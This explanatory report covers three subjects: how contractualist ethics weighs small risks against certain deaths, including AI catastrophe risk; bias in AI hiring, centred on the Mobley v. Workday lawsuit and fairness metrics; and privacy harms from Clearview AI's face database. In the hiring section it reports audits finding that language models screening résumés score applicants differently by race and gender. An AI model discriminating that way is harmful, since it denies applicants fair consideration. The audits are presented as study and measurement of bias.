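In cost-benefit analysis, enough small losses always outweigh a death. At $10 million a life, one death counts for as much as a loss of $1 each to 10 million people. Many philosophers object that each person in the larger group loses only $1, so none of them has as strong a complaint as the person who dies. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's example of two people in a room who each have a toothache. There is in a sense twice as much pain in the room, but nobody feels twice as much. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

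### The technician and the World Cup

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we must be able to justify our acts to each person separately. Under his theory, called contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a million slight complaints never combine into a serious one. Nor can someone reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

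In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is getting extremely painful electric shocks during the World Cup final. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast for about 15 minutes. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, it outweighs his pain once enough people are watching. A contractualist instead compares his pain with each viewer's disappointment separately. Each viewer loses far less than he does, so the contractualist concludes that we should interrupt the broadcast even if a billion people are watching.

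There are three main positions on when to add up harms to different people. One, full aggregation, always adds them, as cost-benefit analysis does. Another, no aggregation, never adds them and favours whoever has the strongest claim. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that no aggregation goes too far, because it prevents us from saying that a million people each breaking their left leg is worse than one person breaking both legs.

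Partial aggregation adds up only harms that are close enough in size. The most popular version, by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, discards every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side, then adds up the rest according to their strength. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one from death, but curing any number of headaches can't.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, draws a "Sacrifice Test" from Voorhoeve's work to decide when a smaller harm is close enough to a larger one to count against it. It counts only if you would be allowed to refuse to suffer it yourself to spare someone else the larger harm. You may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse a headache, so headaches don't count against a death. The test gives no exact cut-off, and people could disagree about a broken arm,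 for example.

### One certain death or a tiny risk to millions

Risk makes these positions harder to apply. Suppose a government can pay either to treat Ruth, who will certainly die otherwise, or to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 10 million other people. The second option saves ten lives in expectation, so full aggregation favours it by ten to one.

Contractualists disagree about this choice. Those who take the ex ante view judge it by each person's prospects beforehand. Ruth has a claim against certain death, while everyone else has a claim only a millionth as strong, so her claim prevails. Partial aggregation usually gives the same result, because the other claims seem too weak to count against hers.

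On the ex post view, complaints depend on the harms people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be. If the 10 million risks are independent, like the risks of separate accidents, there is a 99.95% chance that at least two of the 10 million will die without the government's help. Their complaints would be as strong as Ruth's and would outnumber hers, so the government should protect the 10 million.

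### Frick's defence of the ex ante view

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger describes. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Parents who thought only of their own child would choose the second, and Frick argues that we can therefore justify it to every child. The ex post view seems to require the first vaccine, because about a thousand children would die with the second, and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

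Frick also accuses ex post contractualists of a kind of aggregation. If a child took the second vaccine alone and died, she would have no complaint, because it was her best bet. It is odd to give her a strong complaint only because a million others took it too, and one of them would probably have died if she had survived.

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because it seems to allow terrible rules. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) describes a rule that selects a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Beforehand, everyone might expect to gain from it. Frick replies that we must be able to justify each stage of a policy when we carry it out, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling patient. Scanlon has since accepted the ex ante view.

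Rüger argues that this view also aggregates, though it appears not to. In one example, a villain has put each of 26 hostages in a glass box. One box is thin and the other 25 are thick. You must choose whether he shoots at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at the thick ones, leaving all 25 people slightly but permanently disfigured. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), disfigurement lowers each person's score by half a point. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

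Suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage can expect 9.62 points if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so following Frick's view means letting Zeta die. With only 19 people in thick boxes, it would mean saving her. The outcome therefore depends on how many people are in thick boxes, although the harm to each of them is the same. Frick can answer that all the hostages would choose this gamble for themselves. That answer is fair for the vaccine but less convincing here, because Zeta is already in the thin box.

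Another problem is that the ex ante view gives a great deal of priority to identified people. Francis imagines a choice between saving Ted, a Californian, and saving 800 people who will be picked at random from 8 million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted.

Frick accepts this priority up to a point. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 others, which would save two lives in expectation. If the spending would instead protect 1,000 others, saving 20 lives in expectation, he thinks concern for overall well-being should prevail. Francis objects that Frick then needs a rule to stop this concern from justifying the prevention of a huge number of headaches instead of a death. Once he has that rule, the ex ante part of his theory seems unnecessary.

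### Hybrid views

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, keeps the ex ante view but distinguishes ignorance from real chance. If the facts already settle who will die, that person has a full-strength claim, even if nobody knows who it is. This protects Zeta in the opaque box. But if a roulette wheel will kill one of 40 million Californians at random, nothing yet settles who will die, so each person has only a tiny claim. Steuwer would allow that death rather than make one identified man lose a leg, which many people will find hard to accept.

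Suikkanen starts from the ex post view, on which people can object to the harm they suffer, and adds that they can also object to the risk they had to live under. In the vaccine case, a child who dies has a very strong complaint, but children with a paralysed leg can add that the first vaccine made their harm certain. If this added complaint is strong enough, the second vaccine is the better choice. Suikkanen doesn't specify how strong it should be, so the view can fit almost any answer.

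### Do efforts against catastrophe have weak claims behind them?

Curran applies these views to AI with the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe, and funding the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

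On the ex ante view, each patient has a claim against almost certain death, while each citizen has a claim against a risk of 1 in 2 million. Curran argues that claims as weak as the citizens' fail the Sacrifice Test. If a child is choking across the road, you must cross to help, even though there is a tiny chance a car will hit you. So the citizens' claims don't count against the patients', and Arthur should treat the patients.

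Curran accepts that the ex post view could favour the research if the 100 million risks were independent. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one, so the research cannot save just 50 people. It has a 1 in 2 million chance of saving all 100 million and otherwise saves nobody. An ex post contractualist who discounts each possible death by its improbability gets the same tiny claims as before. Steuwer reaches a similar result for a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone in California.

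Contractualists could avoid this by deciding which claims count before discounting them. Death from AI is as bad as death from disease, so the citizens' claims would count, and they are numerous enough to outweigh the competing claims. Curran replies that this would make the theory absurdly cautious. For example, it would forbid a flight path that saves many travellers time but creates a minute risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island.

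Curran's main target is longtermism. She argues that we can seldom improve the prospects of any particular person in the distant future by more than a tiny amount. She assumes that future people have claims just as we do, and sets aside the question of whether our choices determine who will exist. The size of the original danger doesn't affect her argument, because a person's claim depends on how much we can reduce that danger.

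Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* extends this reasoning to charity. It argues that a contractualist donor should fund bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) rather than efforts to prevent extinction, even if those efforts do more good in expectation, because the world's poorest people have much stronger individual claims. But the same reasoning may count against nets. Most children who sleep under one would have survived without it, so a strict contractualist should presumably prefer to treat a child who is certain to die otherwise.

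The argument also depends on how small the reduction in risk is. Shulman and Thornley's proposed programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000 over a decade, 2,000 times as much as Arthur's donation. A duty to save the choking child is less obvious if you must run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to do it, and at 1 in 100 many people would say you may refuse. Partial aggregation might therefore count people's claims to reductions of this size. Curran's case is strongest for individual donors and for effects on the distant future, and weaker for governments that could substantially reduce the risk to people alive now.

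### Francis's reply

Francis argues that small risks of death should count even against certain death. The argument has three steps:

- We should save the 800 New Yorkers in the lottery rather than Ted, so a claim against a 1 in 10,000 risk of death must count against a claim to be saved from certain death.
- Whether one person's claim counts can't depend on how many others share it, or on whether they would all die together. Otherwise we are no longer treating people separately.
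- So the claims still count if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will die at once. With 800 expected deaths at stake, we should protect them rather than save 100 Texans from certain death.

This reasoning favours the 10 million people over Ruth, and Arthur's research over the ten patients, whether or not the risks are independent. To reach these results, Francis separates two questions that Voorhoeve's version treats as one. The worst that could happen to a person determines whether their claim is serious enough to count, while their expected loss determines how much it counts and whether it can exclude other people's claims. A New Yorker's claim therefore counts against Ted's, but it can't exclude a claim to avoid a broken finger. That seems right, since we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians.

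An awkward consequence of the view is that preventing a migraine for everyone in Texas could take priority over saving the life of one Californian chosen at random. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment, which makes up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year, but few people think we must stop. We might feel differently if the systems were certain to kill a few people we could name.

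Steuwer had already objected to the idea that tiny risks of death always matter. Suppose we can save only one of two people, and one of them needs an ambulance, which creates a minute risk of death for other road users. If that risk counts, it breaks the tie, and we must let the person who needs the ambulance die. This is a difficulty, but it seems easier to accept than saving Ted and letting 800 people die.

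The remaining disagreement is that Curran thinks it matters that Arthur's research will almost certainly save nobody, because he couldn't tell the patients that he let them die to save others. But a flood barrier may also never save anyone, and Curran admits that her argument would rule out much of what we do to prevent natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both protect one person from a mass of trivial complaints and allow us to deal with catastrophic risks. Francis's view comes close to doing both, but it protects people from trivial complaints only when their own risk of death is high.

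### Minor convenience and grave injury

Suppose 300 million people use an AI assistant and each would pay $5 a year for the convenience. Every year, its mistakes about medicines gravely injure about five users. Even if each injury counts as a $10 million loss, the annual harm is $50 million and the annual benefit is $1.5 billion, so full aggregation favours keeping the assistant.

If the company knew which five people it would injure, it could not justify the injuries to them, since $5 of convenience is trivial compared with a grave injury. If it doesn't know, each user faces a risk of 1 in 60 million. If we value avoiding an injury at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth about 17 cents, much less than the $5 of convenience. In that case, the ex ante view and Francis's view allow the assistant, because each user can expect to gain. A simple ex post view forbids it, but would probably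 also forbid in-flight entertainment.

On Frick's version, a company has some reason not to find out who is in danger, because knowing would strengthen those people's claims. He allows it to remain ignorant only if finding out would cost more than we could reasonably expect it to spend. Steuwer's version is stricter. Suppose the assistant always gives the wrong dose for one rare drug. The people who will take the drug and follow that advice may already have full-strength claims, even if the company doesn't know who they are. Fixing the error might mean adding a warning that delays other users by a few seconds, and none of them could reasonably object to that.

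### Creating a risk and failing to reduce one

Item (d) in the invented list is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI system kills everyone. If people get only convenience in return, a contractualist can condemn it without adding up harms across people, because each person bears a risk that, at $10 million a life, is worth $10,000 to avoid.

But suppose the same system is certain to cure one patient who would otherwise die. Her claim is a thousand times as strong as anyone else's. An ex ante contractualist who never aggregates claims, and who doesn't care where a risk comes from, would have to release the system even though it would cause 100,000 expected deaths. Almost nobody would accept that. Francis's view avoids this conclusion by adding up the claims against the risk. A contractualist who won't add them up needs to explain why creating a risk is worse than failing to remove one.

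Rethink Priorities notes that causing harm seems harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Suikkanen extends this to risk with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. If someone plays Russian roulette by pointing the gun at you, you can complain even if it doesn't fire, because they put your life in danger. Your complaint is stronger when the risk is more serious. This supports the view that a developer can wrong people by exposing them to a risk of death, even if the disaster never happens.

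Such a complaint can't always be decisive, or it would be wrong for anyone to drive a car or fly over the island. It should be stronger when the risk is large, when people haven't agreed to it and when they get little in return. All three could be true of an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. None of these philosophers says how much more a created risk should count, so the distinction can't produce a precise ranking.

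It does limit what follows from Curran's argument. Arthur did not create the danger from AI and only has to decide whether to reduce it. Someone could agree that he should treat the patients and still hold that a company must not create the danger. A government that licenses the company's system is harder to place, because it doesn't build anything dangerous but permits a company to do so.

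## Is a biased hiring system inefficient, unfair or a violation of rights?

A biased hiring system can waste talent, reject more people from one group than from another, or breach a duty owed to applicants. Economists, fairness researchers and lawyers each test for one of these, and the same system can pass one test and fail another.

### When discrimination costs nothing

Prejudice is one of two reasons economists give for why an employer might discriminate. Gary Becker modelled it in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), where a prejudiced employer acts as if a minority worker cost more than her wage. Suppose she would produce $60,000 a year for a wage of $50,000, but the employer dislikes her group enough to treat the wage as $65,000. He leaves the job empty and gives up $10,000 in profit. If she then takes a job in which she produces only $45,000, the economy loses $15,000 of output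 a year. An efficiency test detects this loss. Becker expected less prejudiced rivals to profit by hiring the people others turned away.

The other reason is statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses a group's average to judge an individual. In the model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, the employer sees a test score *y*, which is an imperfect guide to how productive the applicant would be, and estimates

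productivity = γ × *y* + (1 − γ) × group average,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the test is. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two applicants both score 70. One comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. The estimates are 65 and 60, so the first applicant gets the job. If the averages are accurate, this is the best prediction the employer can make, and ignoring the groups would probably lead to a slightly less productive workforce. An efficiency test finds nothing wrong.

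That result may not hold, because the averages it relies on may be out of date. The test may also be less reliable for one group and fail to identify its best members, in which case a better test would raise output. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury described another problem in 1993. If employers expect little from a group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the low expectation comes true. Statistical discrimination can therefore be wasteful for a country over a generation even if it is efficient for an individual employer in the short term.

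US law prohibits some statistical discrimination even when the averages are accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that the law protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. This rights-based answer can't cover every generalisation. An employer who requires a degree also judges people by a group average, and the law allows that because graduates are not a protected group.

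### Two groups of 100 applicants

Fairness researchers have several tests for gaps between groups. In the following invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a filter decides who gets an interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants selected | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 4 |
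| Share of the qualified whom the filter selects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the unqualified whom the filter selects | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants whom the filter selects | 50% | 20% |

The filter passes two tests. A qualified applicant has the same chance of selection in either group, and an employer can trust a selection equally in both. But an unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to be selected as one from B. The filter also fails the four-fifths rule, a guideline US agencies adopted in 1978, which says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. B's rate is 40% of A's.

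No adjustment can fix all of this, because the four percentages depend on each other. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *r* the share of the qualified whom the filter selects, and *v* the share of those selected who are qualified. The filter selects *r* × *p* qualified people for each applicant in the group. It therefore also selects *r* × *p* × (1 − *v*)/*v* unqualified people, and dividing by the share who are unqualified gives the rate at which they pass:

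*f* = *r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *r* and *v* are the same in both groups, *f* must differ whenever *p* does. In the example, the first two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 in A and 0.25 in B, so *f* is 20% in A and 5% in B. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), during a dispute over software that predicts reoffending. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the filter never selects an unqualified person. Even a perfect filter would fail the four-fifths rule, because it would select 50 people from A and 20 from B.

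Improving the filter on one measure makes it worse on another. To equalise the rates at which unqualified applicants are selected, the filter could let through 16 unqualified people from B instead of 4. It would then select 32 people from B, only half of them qualified, and the selection ratio would rise to 0.64, still below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. To satisfy the rule without selecting fewer people from A, it would have to select 40 from B, at least half of them unqualified. It could instead cut A's selections to 25, but that would level down, rejecting at least 25 qualified people from A without helping anyone in B.

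The first two tests depend on knowing who is qualified, which the developer usually learns from past managers' ratings. Suppose the managers underrated group B, and 30 of its applicants are really qualified. The records would still show the filter selecting 80% of B's qualified applicants, but the true figure would be between 53% and 67%, depending on how many of the four "unqualified" people it selected are really qualified. The four-fifths rule needs no judgement about who is qualified, which is the best argument for using it as a warning sign.

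### From a gap to a breach

A lawyer wants to know whether the employer broke a duty, which can happen in two ways under US law. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disproportionately affects a protected group, whatever the intention. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

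A disparate impact case has three stages. The applicants show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with less effect on the group. In the example, the ratio of 0.4 would get group B's applicants through the first stage. The employer would reply that 80% of the people it selects are qualified, and the case would probably depend on whether an equally useful filter with less effect on group B exists.

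The doctrine therefore combines all three conceptions. A gap between groups starts the inquiry, the employer can defend the practice on efficiency grounds by showing business necessity, and the court decides whether the employer breached a duty. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so a developer can't close the gap by lowering the threshold for group B.

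### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring concerns Workday, whose software collects and screens job applications for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools, that he was qualified, and that he got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age.

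The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the amended complaint that July. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

Workday argued that anti-discrimination law binds employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates. But she held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable if an employer used its software to filter out everyone over 40, because the software takes no part in the decision. Lin also considered a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically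 Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally, and without liability for agents it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Under her ruling, applicants in such a case can hold the vendor to the duty not to discriminate.

Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to go ahead but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but the law distinguishes between knowing that a rule will disadvantage a group and intending that result.

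The later rulings have mostly gone against Workday:

- In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, who could then receive notice and choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard of proof at this stage a low bar. Workday had warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not accept that as a reason to leave them uninformed.
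- In March 2026, she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) notes.
- On 22 June 2026, CNA reports, she let claims under Californian law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
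- On 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies it, and says that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

### What the evidence can show

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they claim that the disparity in rejections exceeds 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women. These figures measure how unlikely a gap is to arise by chance and are a poor guide to its size. With a million applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 35.6% and 34.4% would be about 18 standard deviations apart but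 would easily pass the four-fifths rule. In the example with 100 applicants in each group, the much larger gap between 50% and 20% is only about 4.4 standard deviations. To judge the size of the gap, an economist or a fairness researcher would want the selection rates themselves.

Workday replied on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings, in which Workday opposes the new classes and asks Lin to break up the age group of more than 15,000 people. Workday says the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data and work only if a customer switches them on. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and the third suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silences from nearly 500 employers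 that had not enabled a feature as from the 112 that had.

That last point comes from the plaintiffs' own accounts, and people who join such a lawsuit have usually had little success anywhere, so it may not hold for applicants in general. If it did, it would suggest that something other than the software caused the rejections. It would be better to compare the gap between groups at employers with the features to the gap at employers without them. The plaintiffs could not make even a simple comparison for age. Their expert did not analyse age because, Workday says, the data the company had to hand over did not include it. Law360 also reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data.

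Whether there is one system or many matters for fairness as well as procedure. Suppose five employers use separate filters, each of which misses 20% of qualified applicants at random. A qualified person who applies to all five has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all five use the same filter, and it always gives the same person the same result, the chance is 1 in 5. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one arbitrary rejection may not wrong anyone, but that shutting the same person out of a whole field of work is a moral problem. Comparing groups would not reveal this problem if the filter missed the same share of qualified applicants in each group.

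Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if she breaks up the age group, Workday wants its members to remain free to sue individually. Few people would sue individually over one rejected job application.

### The US government gives up disparate impact

While this case continued, the federal government stopped supporting disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, had backed Mobley in 2024. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December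 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the lending and housing agencies have moved to drop it from theirs.

None of this repeals the 1991 law, so applicants can still sue, but they have lost an ally that could investigate employers, demand documents and pay for a case. This matters especially for AI, because people often don't know that software has screened them.

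The government argues on constitutional grounds that an employer who can be sued over any gap will start to hire by race to avoid being sued, and that a law which pushes people towards racial balancing conflicts with the guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the same problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because few Black candidates had done well enough.

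Defenders of the doctrine answer that a gap alone doesn't make an employer liable, since the employer can justify a practice that the job requires. They add that the doctrine exposes intentional discrimination that nobody can prove. The Supreme Court gave that reason in 2015 when it allowed disparate impact claims in housing, though it warned against using them to impose quotas.

In the two-group example, the government's worry is realistic. Without a better filter, an employer can get from 0.4 to 0.8 only by taking unqualified people from B or turning away qualified people from A. The argument is much weaker where a filter penalises something irrelevant to the job. An employer that stops counting gaps in employment changes the rule for everyone and classifies nobody by race or disability. Ending the whole doctrine to prevent quotas also removes the pressure to make changes like this.

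### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU has kept its version of the doctrine, which it calls indirect discrimination. Under its equality directives, an employer may not use a neutral rule that would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives contain no four-fifths rule, and because the test is whether a rule "would" disadvantage a group, a claimant can argue from its likely effect without waiting for statistics on rejected applicants. A filter that penalises career breaks, for example, is open to challenge because women take more of them.

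Like American law, European law limits efforts to equalise results by group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Claimants also have trouble getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else or on what grounds, although a complete refusal to disclose information could count against the employer.

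### Audits of language models

Researchers can test a model for bias without waiting for a lawsuit by sending it identical résumés under different names. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable white men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a set score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of success by about 1 to 3 percentage points. That seems small for one applicant, but it could alter tens of thousands of decisions among a million applicants.

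Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found the opposite bias, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models they tested treated groups almost equally when the instructions were simple and told them not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Removing names did not remove the bias, because the models could infer race from an applicant's college, much as Mobley alleges of Workday's tools. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender cut the gaps to below 2.5%.

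All these models are now old, and the opposite results for Black men show that an audit under one set of instructions may not predict how a model behaves under another. Swapping names also tests for only one kind of bias, a reaction to the name itself, which resembles disparate treatment. Both copies of the résumé have the same employment gaps, so a model that penalises such gaps would pass the test.

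A bias in favour of Black applicants would still be a problem in US law. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might regard this bias as less harmful than the reverse, because the people it rejects are more likely to find another job, but a rejected applicant's claim against the employer would be just as strong.

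## What is lost when AI takes away privacy?

People whose faces are in a database without their consent, as in item (b) of the invented list, may never notice any loss, whereas a rejected job applicant has at least missed out on a job. The best-known real case is Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from public websites. Its software measures the geometry of each face, so a customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, with links to the source pages. The results can reveal someone's name, friends, politics or religion. Clearview claims to have more than 100 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Houston-area police withdraw proposed $288K Clearview AI facial recognition contract*.

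There are two main accounts of what is wrong with AI taking away privacy. On the dignity account, cataloguing people without their consent wrongs them even if it has no further consequences. On the information-economics account, privacy is control over information, which can do harm as well as good, so losing privacy is bad only if the loss does more harm than good.

### Clearview in the courts

European regulators have mostly taken the first view. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, as the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024) reports, and ordered changes that would in effect end the company's operations in the EU. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable",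 according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. He may be right about enforcement, since the Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview ignores the fines and that EU regulators have found no way to enforce them. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose the company's managers to prison.

Clearview did contest its British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed that. It held that collecting and sorting faces automatically for possible later use can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if no human is watching. The Court of Appeal began hearing Clearview's appeal on 19 October 2026. The company argues that it does not monitor behaviour and that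 an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If it loses, a lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified.

In the United States, legal protection of privacy depends heavily on where people live. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets a victim claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2022, Clearview settled a case under this law by accepting a permanent ban on giving private companies access to its database unless it complies with the law. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

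A separate class action covers everyone in the United States whose face is in the database. Clearview could not afford large damages, so it offered the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. A federal appeals court set aside the approval of this settlement on 13 July 2026. Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, explains that nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get one share. The court did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company, or to a settlement that lets Clearview carry on.

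Public Citizen, the campaign group that represented the class members who appealed, argued that the settlement would make people endorse the activity they had sued over. For an economist, a stake worth $50 compensates as well as $50 in cash. On the dignity account, the stake is a strange remedy because the victims would gain more if Clearview sold more searches of their faces. The ten-to-one ratio, which reflects the strength of state laws, is also hard to justify on this account, because Clearview does the same thing to a face from Ohio as to one from Illinois.

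### From private letters to data protection

The dignity account goes back to *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who were worried about instant cameras and newspaper gossip. Courts already stopped people from publishing other people's private letters, whether or not the letters were worth any money. An English court had even banned a catalogue that only described etchings by Queen Victoria and Prince Albert. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts were protecting an "inviolate personality" rather than property, and that the same principle should cover photographs.

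Their right ended once a person published the facts themselves, so it would do little to protect someone who had posted a holiday photograph. American law still has this gap. Hamilton calls the nationwide claim against Clearview speculative, partly because the company collected only pictures that anyone could see.

Later writers made dignity more central. Edward Bloustein argued in 1964 that an intrusion is an affront to dignity whether or not it damages reputation or causes distress. In 1983, Germany's Constitutional Court held that people have a right to decide, in principle, how others use their data. It reasoned that computers can combine harmless details into a profile, so no personal data is trivial any longer. The GDPR follows this approach. It also covers public photographs and has stricter rules for biometric data that identifies people. Consent is only one of the legal bases it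 accepts, so people can't veto every use of their data.

Passers-by also see and remember our faces without asking, but they can't look up a stranger's name whenever they like, as Clearview's customers can. Holding such a database gives a company power over people, much as secretly copying their house keys would. This is a good argument against Clearview, but it doesn't apply to every case of copying faces. If a student scrapes a million faces, encrypts the file and deletes it the next day, nobody gains any power, and the only complaint left is the lack of consent, which seems slight.

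### Seven kinds of privacy harm

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove list seven types of harm that can follow from a breach of privacy. The examples here apply these to a face database.

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A stalker identifies a woman and attacks her |
| Economic | An innocent suspect loses her home while she is in jail |
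| Reputational | Neighbours hear of a false arrest |
| Psychological | Someone who was wrongly arrested fears it will happen again |
| Autonomy | People avoid a protest because the police could identify them |
| Discrimination | One ethnic group suffers most of the false arrests |
| Relationship | A source stops trusting a journalist after a photograph reveals their meetings |

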